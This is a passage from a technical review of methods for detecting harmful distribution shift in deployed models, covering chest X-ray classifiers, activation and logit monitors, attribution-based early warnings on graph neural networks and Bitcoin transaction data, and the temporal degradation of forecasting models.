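Sample size also mattered greatly in their simulated shifts. When they replaced part of the recent sample with scans of men, the p-value with 500 scans per sample never fell below 0.1, even with half the sample replaced. With 4,000 scans per sample, it fell below 0.05 once they replaced 40%. The hospital system contributed about 4,000 usable scans a month to the study, so collecting the larger sample would take about a month there and much longer at a small clinic.

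The detectors were also more sensitive to increases in some patient groups than in others. Replacing 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, while patients over 65 required 30%. Young patients made up 6% of the population, so the 5% replacement nearly doubled their share, while the 30% replacement raised the share of older patients only from 62% to 73%. This could explain the age difference, but it does not explain why the detectors found an increase in inpatients more easily than one in outpatients, since inpatients were more common. Kore and colleagues do not determine the cause.

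*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) found that a shift in patients' sex was even harder to detect. The study used retinal photographs and trained a second network to tell old images from new ones. After training on 30,000 images, the network detected the shift in 79% of trials, whereas 500 images were enough to detect a change in image quality.

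The eye-disease classifier in that study found between 50% and 79% of the cases that needed referral, depending on the patient's ethnicity, though the lowest figure comes from a group that supplied about 1% of the images. The classifier could therefore become less accurate at a clinic whose mix of patients changed, even if every image looked familiar.

### An alarm while performance holds

When a detector raises an alarm but the classifier's performance holds, the alarm may be early or irrelevant. It is early if the change is weakening something the classifier relies on, but not yet enough to lower performance. It is irrelevant if the change affects parts of the image the classifier doesn't use, or if the classifier handles the new scans as well as the old.

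The alarm does not distinguish these cases. In the worked example, the same alarm was correct for the classifier that relied mostly on the token and false for the one that relied mostly on the shadows.

In Trillium's data, average AUROC never dropped after the first wave, so the alarm was false if harm means a drop in that average. This is a narrow definition of harm, because the average covers 14 old findings and a classifier could mislabel a new disease without lowering it. When the researchers varied the mix of hospital sites, scores for single findings changed more than averages did. The labels also came from software that reads radiology reports, and the researchers warn that drift can distort such labels and so hide a real decline.

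Kore and colleagues therefore treat a drift alarm as a reason to re-evaluate the classifier. Re-evaluation is useful even if the hospital already checks labelled samples. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital labels 90 men and 10 women each month to match its patient mix, so it measures an error rate of 11%. If the mix shifts to 90% women and the hospital keeps the old sampling plan, it still measures 11%, although the true rate is now 19%.

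With fresh labels, the hospital can check whether accuracy has already fallen, but not whether the alarm was early. To check that, it would need to test the classifier's behaviour, for example by masking the tokens on some of the new scans.

The false-alarm rate also depends on how often the hospital tests. A threshold of 0.05 allows a false alarm in one test out of 20, so a hospital that tests every month for four years should expect two or three false alarms even if nothing changes. Kore and colleagues did not correct for repeated testing.

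### A change that cannot affect the answer

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, built a case in which an alarm is certain to be irrelevant. They call a change detectable if it moves the monitored numbers more than chance would, task-relevant if it alters information the classifier uses for its outputs, and harmful if it worsens a chosen measure of performance.

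They used two public X-ray classifiers, which had learned from different American collections, and tested them on a third. In each network, the last layer turns 1,024 activations h into raw scores called logits,

z = Wh + b,

and a further step converts the logits into probabilities. Since there are far more activations than outputs, many changes to h cancel out. If a network had only two activations and z = h₁ + h₂, adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second would leave z the same. All changes δ for which Wδ = 0 form the null space of W. For the complete last layer of these classifiers, the null space has 1,013 of the 1,024 dimensions.

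To build such a change, the researchers took the direction v in which the activations vary most and removed the part that affects the outputs:

v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv,

where ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, a generalised form of matrix inversion. They added v_null to the activations of every scan at three strengths in both classifiers, which makes six tests. No output changed by more than 0.0000000000001.

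One monitor compared the activations, compressed to 64 numbers, and another compared the logits for five diseases. Both used an approximation to MMD on windows of 200 scans. The activation monitor raised an alarm in all six tests and the logit monitor in none. The representation had changed in all six, but none of these changes could have altered a patient's result. Their MMD values were also within the range that ordinary image changes produced.

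The activation monitor could also miss changes, because it tracked only the 64 numbers left after compressing the activations. When the researchers moved the activations in a direction those numbers do not cover, it raised no alarm in six tests.

Six other changes did alter the outputs, by adding the same amount to all five logits. The activation monitor detected five of them and the logit monitor three. Neither monitor was consistently more sensitive, because with a second pair of networks the logit monitor detected all four of the larger changes and the activation monitor detected none of the six.

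### Thirty image changes and several kinds of harm

The same study altered the scans themselves in ways such as changing the brightness, blurring, rotating and covering the centre, using ten alterations at three strengths each. Across these 30 conditions and both classifiers, the activation monitor raised an alarm 97% of the time and the logit monitor 52%. On unaltered scans, each monitor raised one or two false alarms in 30 tests per classifier, so a general tendency to raise alarms does not explain the activation monitor's higher rate.

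Part of the explanation is that realistic image changes mostly shift activations in directions that don't affect the model's answers. In a typical condition, about 87% of the squared change in activations lay in the null space for the five diseases and had no effect on their logits. The remaining 13% did affect the logits, and that share is about 26 times what a change in a random direction would give.

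Badea and colleagues tested which signals predict harm by fitting a simple regression from each signal to the measured harm. They fitted it on one classifier and nine of the ten kinds of image change, then predicted the harm that the tenth kind caused in the other classifier. The table gives the average prediction error divided by that of a baseline that always guesses the mean harm from the nine kinds. A value below 1 means the signal predicted harm better than the baseline.

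| Signal | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, MMD | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Logits, MMD | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Probabilities, MMD | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Probabilities, change in mean | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Predicted high errors | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The study's main measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the disease is present, 0 if not). The change in mean probability best predicted harm on this measure, while the activation signal was no better than the baseline. The ranking reversed for AUROC and for F1, which combines missed cases and false positives at a fixed threshold.

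The reversal makes sense for the mean probability. If an overexposed scanner raises every patient's predicted risk by 10 percentage points, the Brier score changes but AUROC stays the same, because the patients' ranking doesn't change. This wouldn't affect a hospital that uses the classifier to sort its worklist, but a hospital that tells patients their predicted risk would mislead them.

Badea and colleagues conclude that no signal was best for every outcome, but MMD on the logits or on the probabilities beat the baseline in all five columns. That may matter more to a hospital that can't predict which harm will occur. The planned statistical analysis covered only the Brier comparison, where both probability signals and the change in mean logits passed the test for superiority, but MMD on the logits did not.

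The activation monitor became more sensitive but not more informative when the researchers kept 256 numbers per scan instead of 16. Its alarm rate rose from 92% to 98%, but the error in predicting Brier harm from the change in mean activations also rose, from 0.96 to 1.36 times the baseline error.

These rankings come from weak classifiers, which reached AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714 on unaltered scans when the study's protocol required at least 0.75. The protocol had no rule for what to do if both failed, so the researchers kept them, disclosed the decision and narrowed their claims. The null-space result does not depend on the classifier's quality, because it follows from the algebra of the last layer. It also held in the second pair of networks, which scored 0.765 and 0.772. The ranking of signals is less secure, because the activation signals did beat the baseline for Brier harm in that second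 pair.

The experiment also cannot show whether an alarm would come before the harm. Each altered set of scans appears once, and the same alteration causes both the alarm and the harm, so neither comes first. The alterations did not test a shortcut either, because changing brightness or blur does not reverse the link between a token and a diagnosis.

### Predicting the errors

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, monitor harm more directly by tracking a model's errors as labels arrive and raising an alarm only when the error rate has clearly risen. Their test limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole period of use, so checking after every case does not add false alarms, whereas repeating a drift test does. However, their method needs the labels immediately.

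In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the missing labels with a second model, trained on old labelled data, that predicts the first model's error on each input. They use further labelled data to choose two thresholds, one above which a true error counts as high and one above which a predicted error flags the input. They choose the pair that flags as many high-error inputs as possible while keeping at most 20% of the flags wrong. After deployment, the monitor tracks the share of flagged inputs and raises an alarm when it has risen by more than chance would explain.

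In one of their tests, a network that recognises hair colour relied on a shortcut and did badly on blond men, as in the celebrity photographs of Pezeshki and colleagues. After almost 5,000 random photographs, the researchers switched to showing it mostly blond men. The alarm came after this shift had begun, soon after the true errors would have triggered it. The second model could detect the danger because its labelled data contained blond men.

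In a larger test, the researchers trained income classifiers on American census data from one state each and applied them to other states and later years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Any rise in error counted as harmful, which makes false alarms rarer. The shift began at observation 3,300, and the monitor detected it on average at observation 3,727, 427 observations later.

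The guarantee against false alarms requires that flagged inputs with low error do not become more common. This condition held in about half of the experiments, and where it failed, the increase was often less than 1 percentage point. A broken shortcut can violate the condition badly. In the worked example, if the second model flags scans on which the shadows and the token disagree, the flagged share rises from 14% to 50% of scans when the tokens stop working.

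The resulting alarm is correct for a classifier that uses only the tokens but false for one that uses only the shadows. The second classifier's accuracy stays at 90%, even though flagged scans with a correct diagnosis rise from 4.5% to 45% of all scans. The 20% limit would rule out this way of flagging for both classifiers, because too many of the flagged scans were correctly diagnosed before the change, so it would prevent the useful alarm as well as the false one.

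Badea and colleagues tried a version of the method on their X-rays. Its second model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in error between scans. The share of flagged scans predicted Brier harm no better than the baseline, although it did help with AUROC and F1 (see table). Badea and colleagues had little data to train the second model and left out the sequential test, so they do not count this against Amoukou and colleagues.

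The calibration found thresholds that met the 20% limit, but the published error rates imply that any error above the median then counted as "high". Such a monitor separates the worse half of the scans from the better half, and most scans in the worse half could still be diagnosed correctly.

Work on faster detection also measures delay from the start of the shift. *What Changed?* (2026) compares its own detector with WATCH, a recent method that updates its evidence after every case. On a simulated data stream with sharp changes, WATCH reacted within 34 to 51 cases. The new detector needed 500 to 1,650 more cases but raised no false alarms in those runs. Either detector could react soon enough to limit the damage from a broken shortcut, but neither warns before the shortcut breaks.

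### Monitoring activations or answers

Whether a hospital monitors activations or outputs also affects which real shifts it will notice. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) found that monitoring a classifier's outputs worked best when a disease became more or less common. But this method detected fewer than 5% of shifts in patients' sex on chest X-rays. On mammograms, with 250 examinations, it detected 25% of scanner changes, while detectors that used features from trained image networks detected at least 80%.

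Their method combines the two and then tries to identify the cause of the drift. It estimates the new disease rate, resamples the reference scans to match it, and compares them with the new scans again. If the difference disappears, only the disease rate has changed. If it remains, the images have changed too. The method has no separate category for a change in the link between a cue and the disease.

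An output monitor does not respond to internal changes that leave the answers unaffected, which is an advantage but also makes it a poor source of early warning. If a new scanner makes the lung shadows fainter and the tokens make up for the loss, the answers may stay much the same, leaving little for an output monitor to detect. An activation monitor could detect the fainter shadows, but it would respond the same way to many changes that never matter.

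The null space is specific to one last layer, and Badea and colleagues note that an internal change with no effect today may have one after an update. Kirichenko and colleagues propose retraining the last layer to remedy shortcuts. A hospital that does this would have to work out again which internal changes it can ignore.

A monitor can also fail to raise an alarm while a classifier gets worse. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates gradual drift in mental-health data. During the simulation, the share of a classifier's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, and none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal. A monitor that received labels immediately raised an alarm soon after the decline began, but when labels took months or years to arrive, it raised none before the simulation ended.

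Badea and colleagues recommend that staff check scanners, image processing and the mix of patients when the activations raise an alarm, but withdraw the classifier only on evidence from its outputs or from labels. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, reach a similar view for tumour images. They found that input drift gave early signals that did not always correspond to worse performance, while output confidence tracked the decline more closely.

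This division of work limits needless withdrawals of the classifier, but the hospital must wait for the outputs to change before acting. Staff could act earlier if they also repeated a behavioural probe on recent scans whenever the activations triggered an alarm.

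## Explanations as a warning signal on changing graphs

An activation monitor responds to many changes that never affect a classifier's answers, while an output monitor responds only once the answers change. Attributions, which score each part of an input by its contribution to the answer, might avoid both problems. They should stay the same when something the model ignores changes, and they can change while the answers are still correct. Szandala and Raczkowski used graph classifiers to measure how long before a failure attributions change. Earlier studies of tabular data had examined only whether they change.

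### Explanation shift in tabular data

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) compares how a model's predictions on old and new data break down into contributions from each feature. It calls a difference between the two breakdowns an explanation shift. Each contribution is a Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction when the feature's value becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. To detect a shift, the researchers train a second classifier to tell old explanations from new ones. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference.

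In one of their examples, a model adds two numbers. At first x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and later the two ranges swap. The sums have the same distribution as before, so an output monitor detects no change. But the average contribution of x₁, measured from its old mean, rises from 0 to 1, and that of x₂ falls from 0 to −1. In another example, the drift is in a feature the model doesn't use, and the explanations stay the same.

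Explanation shift outperformed simpler tests only in some cases. When the researchers gradually increased the correlation between two features, explanation shift tracked the increase closely (a correlation of 0.99 with the change), while testing one feature at a time missed it (0.01). Comparing the predictions worked almost as well as explanation shift (0.97). When they mixed an unseen group of people into income data, testing one feature at a time tracked the group's share as well as explanation shift did.

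None of these experiments compared when an alarm went off with when the model failed. An earlier paper by Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022) concluded that explanation shift could be a better indicator of declining performance than shifts in inputs or predictions. In the 2025 paper, Mougan and colleagues are more cautious and write that their method cannot predict a loss of performance. The method also can't detect a change that affects only the link between inputs and labels. In the worked example, each token still contributes the same amount to the answer after the tokens stop predicting pneumonia.

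Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) report in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* that commercial monitoring tools from Amazon and Google treat changing attributions as a sign of a possible decline in performance. They object that nobody has established when this sign is reliable, and that attributions can be sensitive to small changes in the input.

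Attributions can also stay the same while a model gets worse. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added noise to several datasets and compared the features with the highest average Shapley values before and after the change. On a synthetic dataset, a random forest's AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.846, but the top five features and their order did not change. On data about criminal defendants, the false positive rate for the protected group rose from 37.8% to 70.4% while the attributions stayed largely stable. A list of top features is a coarse summary, so comparing the full explanations might have revealed a difference.

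### A frozen classifier and a mask over its edges

Szandala and Raczkowski's main experiment uses artificial graphs with 25 nodes, joined by links called edges. Most positive graphs contain two dense clusters of seven nodes each, A and B, but 35% contain only B. The classifier, a graph neural network, gives each node a vector of numbers, combines it with the vectors of neighbouring nodes, and classifies the graph from the sum of the resulting vectors.

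Both clusters are legitimate evidence of a positive graph, so neither is a shortcut. The experiment is still relevant because the classifier loses one cue and keeps answering correctly from another, like an X-ray classifier that relies on tokens as the lung shadows fade.

The attributions come from a second network modelled on PGExplainer, which *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) introduced. As the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes it, PGExplainer joins the vectors of an edge's two end nodes and predicts from them how likely the edge is to belong in the explanation. It learns to select edges that preserve the classifier's original prediction. The scores at step t form a mask,

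M_t = σ(ℓ_t) ⊙ E_t,

where ℓ_t contains the raw scores and σ converts them to values between 0 and 1. E_t is 1 for each pair of nodes with an edge and 0 for every other pair, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry.

Each run has 130 steps with 64 graphs per step. Both networks learn from the first 22 steps and then stay frozen. The next 23 steps supply labelled graphs for calibration, after which the monitor receives no labels. Drift begins at step 55 and ends at step 115.

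### Coverage as the harm event

The harm event is the failure of a conformal predictor, which turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of candidate answers. The set should contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, here 90%. Coverage is the share of sets that contain the correct answer.

To build the sets, the researchers compute a score for each labelled calibration graph,

s = 1 − p(correct label),

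where p is the classifier's probability. The threshold q̂ is the ⌈0.9(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of the n scores. For a new graph, the set contains every label y for which 1 − p(y) ≤ q̂. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the guarantee holds even if the underlying model fits the data very badly. It does require exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains as the condition that reordering the calibration and new examples would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Drift breaks this condition.

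The lead is L = t_cov − t_attr, the date of the coverage failure minus the date of the attribution alarm. Both dates come from a Page–Hinkley detector, which adds up how far a signal exceeds its normal level, less a tolerance, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With the study's settings, a signal 5 standard deviations above normal would take about five steps to trigger it. The harm event is therefore the step at which the detector confirms a fall in coverage, which can be later than when coverage first falls below 90%. Noise in the coverage figures can delay this date and make the lead look longer.

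This harm event is also much stricter than a drop in accuracy. The median q̂ was 0.018, so a label enters the set only if the classifier gives it a probability of at least 98.2%. A graph whose correct label gets 97% counts as a coverage failure even though the classifier's answer is right.

Szandala and Raczkowski acknowledge that coverage becomes too sensitive when a classifier is almost always certain. In their setting, it could fall up to 53 percentage points short of its target after a harmless change. They made the clusters vary in strength to give the threshold some margin, but coverage was still unstable in 7 of 30 runs with a harmless change. The instability disappeared in graphs with at least 50 nodes, and the median threshold was 0.132 with 100 nodes.

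### Two repairs to the drift score

The basic drift score measures how much importance has disappeared from the edges that mattered most in the reference period:

D(t) = (Σ v_ref,i − Σ v_t,i) / Σ v_ref,i.

Here v_t,i is the importance of edge i at step t, v_ref,i is its importance in the reference period, and both sums run over the edges that were most important in the reference period. If v is the average mask, the score does not separate a change in the model's reliance from a change in the graph. Suppose an edge has a mask value of 0.8 whenever it occurs. If it occurs in 90% of graphs, its average is 0.72. If it later occurs in only 45%, its average falls to 0.36, even though its mask value when present has not changed.

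The first repair divides the average mask a by the share of graphs φ in which the edge occurs,

c_t,i = a_t,i / max(φ_t,i, ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by values near zero. In the example, the result is 0.8 both times.

Szandala and Raczkowski tested this repair by adding a decoy, a cluster that looked like A and eroded at the same rate but had no relation to the label. When the alarm went off, they ranked edges by how much importance each had lost. With the repair, 62% of the top-ranked edges were predictive, compared with none without it, because the decoy's edges then filled the top of the list.

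The second repair addresses the numbering of nodes. A score that tracks "the edge between nodes 3 and 7" makes sense only if those numbers always refer to the same nodes. They don't when nodes are added or removed, or when each graph is a new sample from a larger network. Randomly renumbering the nodes changed the unrepaired score by 0.69, even though the graphs themselves stayed the same.

The repaired score groups edges by structural role instead. A node's degree is its number of edges, and the researchers sort nodes into four bins (a degree of 1, 2 to 3, 4 to 6, or 7 and above). An edge's role is the pair of bins of its two end nodes, which allows ten roles. For a role ρ, the repaired importance is

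c_t(ρ) = m_t(ρ) / max(φ(ρ), ε_ρ),

where m_t(ρ) is the total mask value on edges with that role, φ(ρ) is the number of such edges, and both are averages per graph. Renumbering the nodes leaves this score unchanged.

The researchers then had to choose between the current number of edges and the number in the reference period for φ(ρ). Using the current number would be consistent with the first repair, but it also cancels out the disappearance of edges. Their main score, the mass channel, uses the reference number. When the nodes of A gradually disappeared, this score gave a median lead of 13.0 steps, compared with 6.5 for the version with the current number.

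The mass channel thus partly reverses the first repair, because much of its extra lead comes from the loss of edges rather than from a change in how the model weighs the remaining edges. The decoy test also doesn't apply to the mass channel, since that test used the score for individual edges. A decoy with the same structure as A would have the same roles, and Szandala and Raczkowski acknowledge that a score based on roles can't distinguish the decoy from A.

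### How attributions can move first

An attribution can warn of failure if the classifier has a fallback, for example when B alone is enough to identify a positive graph. The mask then moves from A to B as A erodes, while the answers stay correct.

In an invented example of the sequence, a simple classifier's log-odds for "positive" are −4 + 8A + 8B, where A and B are the strengths of the clusters, each from 0 to 1.

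| State of the clusters | Log-odds | Probability of "positive" | A's share of the positive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 12 | over 99.99% | 50% |
| A at half strength | 8 | 99.97% | 33% |
| A gone | 4 | 98.2% | 0% |
| A gone, B at half strength | 0 | 50% | 0% |

A's share falls from 50% to zero before the probability drops below 98%. The classifier begins to answer wrongly in the last row.

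In ten runs used to check this sequence, the mask moved one or two steps after A stopped being useful and never before. Once the last useful cluster disappeared, accuracy fell within one step. Accuracy fell a median of 33 steps after A stopped being useful.

The lead can't be longer than the transition, the time from the start of the drift to the failure. A sudden collapse of both clusters leaves almost no transition, so Szandala and Raczkowski used it as a control. A positive lead there would have suggested that something other than the fallback mechanism was producing the alarms.

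### Leads under different kinds of drift

The researchers recorded their predictions for six kinds of drift before the main experiment and ran each kind 30 times. In the four gradual kinds, A erodes first and B later. The table gives the median lead, in steps, before coverage failed. The two-channel monitor combines the mass channel with a second score, which they added after one of their predictions failed.

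| Drift | What happens to A | Lead, mass channel | Lead, two channels | Runs with a positive two-channel lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinning | Its edges gradually disappear | 9.0 | 14.5 | 87% |
| Removal | Its nodes gradually disappear | 13.0 | 13.0 | 93% |
| Mixed | Its nodes disappear while harmless edges appear elsewhere | 8.0 | 8.0 | 70% |
| Addition | Its edges reroute through new nodes | −14.0 | 8.5 | 73% |
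| Knockout | It collapses suddenly, together with B | −1.0 | 0.0 | 13% |

The sixth kind was a harmless change that added edges elsewhere and left both clusters intact. The mass channel raised no alarm in any of the 30 runs, but the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%.

The leads varied widely between runs. Under mixed drift, the middle half of the leads ranged from −2 to about 23 steps, so in a quarter of the runs the alarm came at least 2 steps after coverage had failed.

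The failed prediction was for addition, where the mass channel's alarm came 14 steps too late. The rerouted edges had the same roles as the edges they replaced, so the total for each role hardly changed. Changing the roles did not help, as the alarm came a median of 14 steps too late with coarser roles and 18 with finer ones.

To repair this, Szandala and Raczkowski added a score for how importance is distributed over the roles. It converts each c_t(ρ) into a share p_t(ρ) of the total and computes

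½ Σ |p_t(ρ) − p_ref(ρ)|,

which is zero if the shares are the same as in the reference period and approaches 1 as they diverge. The two-channel monitor raises an alarm when either score does. The researchers describe the result for addition as a recovered failure and not as a confirmed prediction, because they designed the second score after seeing the first one fail. They set its threshold on 20 harmless runs and then had one false alarm in 10 others, too few to estimate the rate well.

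Another control left both clusters intact but made the edges denser throughout the graph. Coverage failed in all 30 runs, and the mass channel never raised an alarm. The researchers had predicted this, because the harm did not come from losing the evidence that the mask tracks. The distribution score did respond, so the two-channel monitor raised an alarm in 29 of the 30 runs.

These controls are a weaker test of the mass channel than they appear, because the channel registers only losses of importance, and the harmless change and the density change both add edges. A harder control would remove edges that the classifier doesn't need, as the decoy did.

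### Fallback ability and the length of the lead

The classifiers differed in how well they had learned B. To measure this before any drift, the researchers deleted A from the labelled reference graphs and tested each classifier's accuracy. Of 30 classifiers, 18 reached the preset threshold of 96% and 12 did not.

Among the 18, the median lead was 29.0 steps under removal, 20.5 under thinning and 14.0 under mixed drift. Among the 12, the median lead was −3.5 steps, and fewer than half the runs had a positive lead. The researchers conclude that a classifier without a fallback gives no warning.

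The removal results fit this conclusion less well. The lead was positive in all 18 removal runs with a strong fallback, but also in 10 of the 12 without one. This may be because the mass channel responds directly to missing edges, whether or not the classifier has a fallback.

The timing also suggests that coverage often failed for some reason other than the loss of the last evidence. Counted from the start of the drift at step 55, the median transition was 22 steps under mixed drift, 30 under removal and 35 under thinning. Coverage in these cases typically failed at about steps 77, 85 and 90, before B began to erode at step 91. The typical failure came later than that only under addition, at about step 99.

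The strict threshold probably explains this. If B counted for 7.5 instead of 8 in the invented classifier, the classifier's probability after losing A would be 97.1%. The answer would still be correct, but coverage would fail. For many runs, the published lead therefore measures the time until the classifier became less certain. The time until it made many errors would be longer.

Szandala and Raczkowski also report that runs with longer transitions tended to have longer leads, with a rank correlation of 0.79 over 150 runs. This is weaker support for the mechanism than it seems, because the transition is t_cov − t_onset and the lead is t_cov − t_attr, so both increase whenever coverage fails later. The two would tend to be correlated even if the alarm dates were unrelated to the failure.

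Leads were similar on larger graphs. With 50, 70 and 100 nodes, the median lead was 15.5 to 20.5 steps under removal and 11.5 to 16.5 steps under mixed drift, with ten runs per setting. The mass channel still raised no alarms in the harmless runs and missed the harmful change in density.

### Other monitors on the same runs

To compare monitors fairly, the researchers set each one to the lowest tested threshold that produced no false alarms in the 30 harmless runs. The table shows the median lead over all 150 runs with thinning, removal, mixed drift, addition or knockout. The last column gives the share of runs with increased edge density in which the monitor raised an alarm, which was correct in those runs.

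| Monitor | Median lead in steps | Alarms under harmful density change |
|---|---|---|
| Mass channel | 3.0 | 0% |
| Distribution over roles | −0.5 | 93% |
| Two channels together | 5.0 | 93% |
| Drift in node degrees | 8.0 | 100% |
| Drift in the classifier's internal vectors | 0.0 | 97% |
| Repaired score for individual edges | 10.5 | 0% |

The degree monitor applies maximum mean discrepancy to the number of edges per node, without using the classifier or its explanations. It gave a longer median lead than the mass channel and also detected the harmful change in density. The score for individual edges gave the longest lead, but it works only if node numbers keep their meaning.

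The researchers set the thresholds on the same harmless runs they used to measure the false-alarm rate, so the rate of zero is optimistic for every monitor. The degree monitor also depended heavily on its threshold, and at the default setting it raised false alarms in 87% of the harmless runs. Szandala and Raczkowski argue that the attributions give a more specific signal, because a degree monitor can't distinguish a change in what the model relies on from a change in the graph. But the mass channel also responds to missing edges, which weakens this argument.

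Predictive uncertainty, measured as the average entropy of the answers, gave no early warning at any threshold. This is unsurprising because the harm event is so strict. When the classifier's probability for the correct label falls below 98.2%, entropy rises and coverage fails for the same reason.

A counterfactual score, which measures whether deleting an edge would change the prediction, also gave no advance warning. Its alarms came a median of 7 steps too late, with no positive lead in ten runs. In the same comparison, the mask gave a median lead of 24.5 steps and a gradient-based score gave 22.0. Because these two methods agree, the lead is less likely to be an artefact of one explainer.

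Szandala and Raczkowski explain that the counterfactual score follows changes in the prediction, which happen at about the same time as the failure. A behavioural probe that counts only changed answers can also miss a growing dependence while plenty of evidence remains. For example, a full cluster of seven nodes has 21 edges, so deleting one edge will rarely change the answer.

Deleting all of B at once would be a different test. Once A had eroded, this deletion should change many answers, even while the classifier was still accurate on unedited graphs. The researchers did not include this test among the monitors. A hospital that removes tokens from recent scans should likewise record changes in both probability and diagnosis.

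### Bitcoin transactions

The researchers tested on real graphs using the Elliptic dataset, in which nodes are Bitcoin transactions and edges are payment flows. *The Shape of Money Laundering* (2024) reports that it contains 204,000 transactions, about 2% labeled illicit and 21% labeled licit. The classifier judges a transaction from a sample of the transactions within two payments of it. Each sample numbers its nodes separately, so a score that follows individual edges is meaningless here. Renumbering the nodes changed that score by 0.83 and left the score based on roles unchanged.

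In one experiment, the researchers added a gradual drift to otherwise stable data. They first removed the best-connected transaction around each one they were studying, then gave illicit transactions the features of licit ones, as criminals might do to avoid detection. They counted a detected rise in the error rate as harm. They could not use coverage to measure harm because, in 14 of 15 runs, the threshold for illicit transactions was so loose that the prediction sets never excluded that label, which made coverage look perfect even though the sets were useless.

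The mass channel raised an alarm in all 15 runs during the first stage. Harm occurred in 14 of them, and the alarm came before it in 13. The median lead across the 14 runs was 27 steps. The mass channel raised no false alarms in 15 runs without drift. The degree monitor had a longer median lead of 32 steps but raised 2 false alarms.

The researchers chose when the second stage would begin, and that choice largely determined the 27 steps. Removing well-connected transactions doesn't cause criminals to imitate licit payments. If the first stage had occurred alone, the same alarm would presumably have gone off and no failure would have followed. The controls contained no change, so they did not test this case.

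The dataset also includes a real event, the sudden closure of a dark market at time step 43. *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (2019), the paper that introduced the data, found that every method it tested did poorly after the closure. Even a random forest retrained after each step with the correct labels could not reliably identify the new illicit transactions.

None of Szandala and Raczkowski's label-free monitors gave a warning before the closure or an alarm when it happened. The mass channel responds only to a fall in the importance of the original roles, but that importance rose as coverage of illicit transactions collapsed. The researchers attribute the lack of any signal to how sudden the closure was, which left the classifier no period of relying on a fallback.

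Their coverage figures suggest that some of the deterioration began before the closure. With a separate threshold for illicit transactions, coverage of that class was 90.4% during calibration. It then collapsed in 14 of the 15 runs, at a median of three steps before the closure. The monitors also missed this earlier decline.

An operator who tracked only average coverage would also have missed it. With one threshold for both classes, coverage of illicit transactions fell from 68.1% during calibration to 45.9% over the monitored period and 8.3% after the closure. Average coverage rose from 90.1% during calibration to 93.2% after the closure, because illicit transactions were only about a tenth of the labelled data.

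In these tests, the researchers also used the true labels, which an operator would not have, to give each batch a fixed mix of licit and illicit transactions, so that changes in the mix would not affect the attributions. They did not report how the attribution scores behave on ordinary batches.

### Testing for a fallback before use

An attribution alarm of this kind means that the classifier has lost some of the evidence it used to rely on. Whether it then fails depends on the evidence that remains. In every gradual run, the researchers went on to erode B. If B had stayed intact, a classifier with a strong fallback could have kept answering correctly, and the alarm would have been false by the usual definition. It would still have been useful to an operator who wanted to know that the classifier had less evidence to fall back on.

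The fallback test requires labelled data and a correct guess about which evidence will erode first. Szandala and Raczkowski leave a version without labels to future work. Their training data also strongly encouraged the classifiers to learn a fallback, because 35% of positive graphs contained only B. Where two cues almost always occur together, a classifier may learn little about the weaker one because of gradient starvation.

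A hospital could run this test by hiding the lungs on labelled scans. If its classifier still detected pneumonia, the classifier would have a fallback, and its attributions might move to the tokens well before its accuracy fell. But the same result would already show that the classifier can use a shortcut to detect pneumonia without the lungs visible, which is reason to investigate it before any drift begins.

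Szandala and Raczkowski note that nobody has yet tested their method on real graph data in which harm develops naturally and gradually. Such a test would need a data stream in which the evidence weakens without an experimenter setting the schedule, and in which labels eventually arrive to show when the model failed.

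## Clinical and forecasting models followed over months in service

Weather and flight-delay forecasts are useful for studying gradual failure because conditions change naturally and the correct answers arrive quickly. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) used such data to measure how a model's error grows with the time since its training. Clinical data also change naturally, but the correct answers can take weeks to arrive, so hospitals have a greater need for monitors that work without labels.

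### Long stability followed by a jump in error

Vela and colleagues used 32 datasets. Two cover weather in Basel, four cover waiting times at outpatient clinics, 15 cover departure delays at American airports, and 11 cover stock prices. They trained four types of model on each dataset to predict a number instead of a category: ridge regression (a linear model), random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. This gives 128 pairs of model type and dataset.

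They then ran 20,000 simulated deployments. Each one picks a random date t₀, trains a model on the year of data before it, and tests the model dT days later. The relative error is

E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error. A value of 2 means that the error has doubled. For a model that at first explained 90% of the variation in its target, this would reduce the share to 80%. For one that explained 70%, it would reduce the share to 40%, assuming the target varies as much as before.

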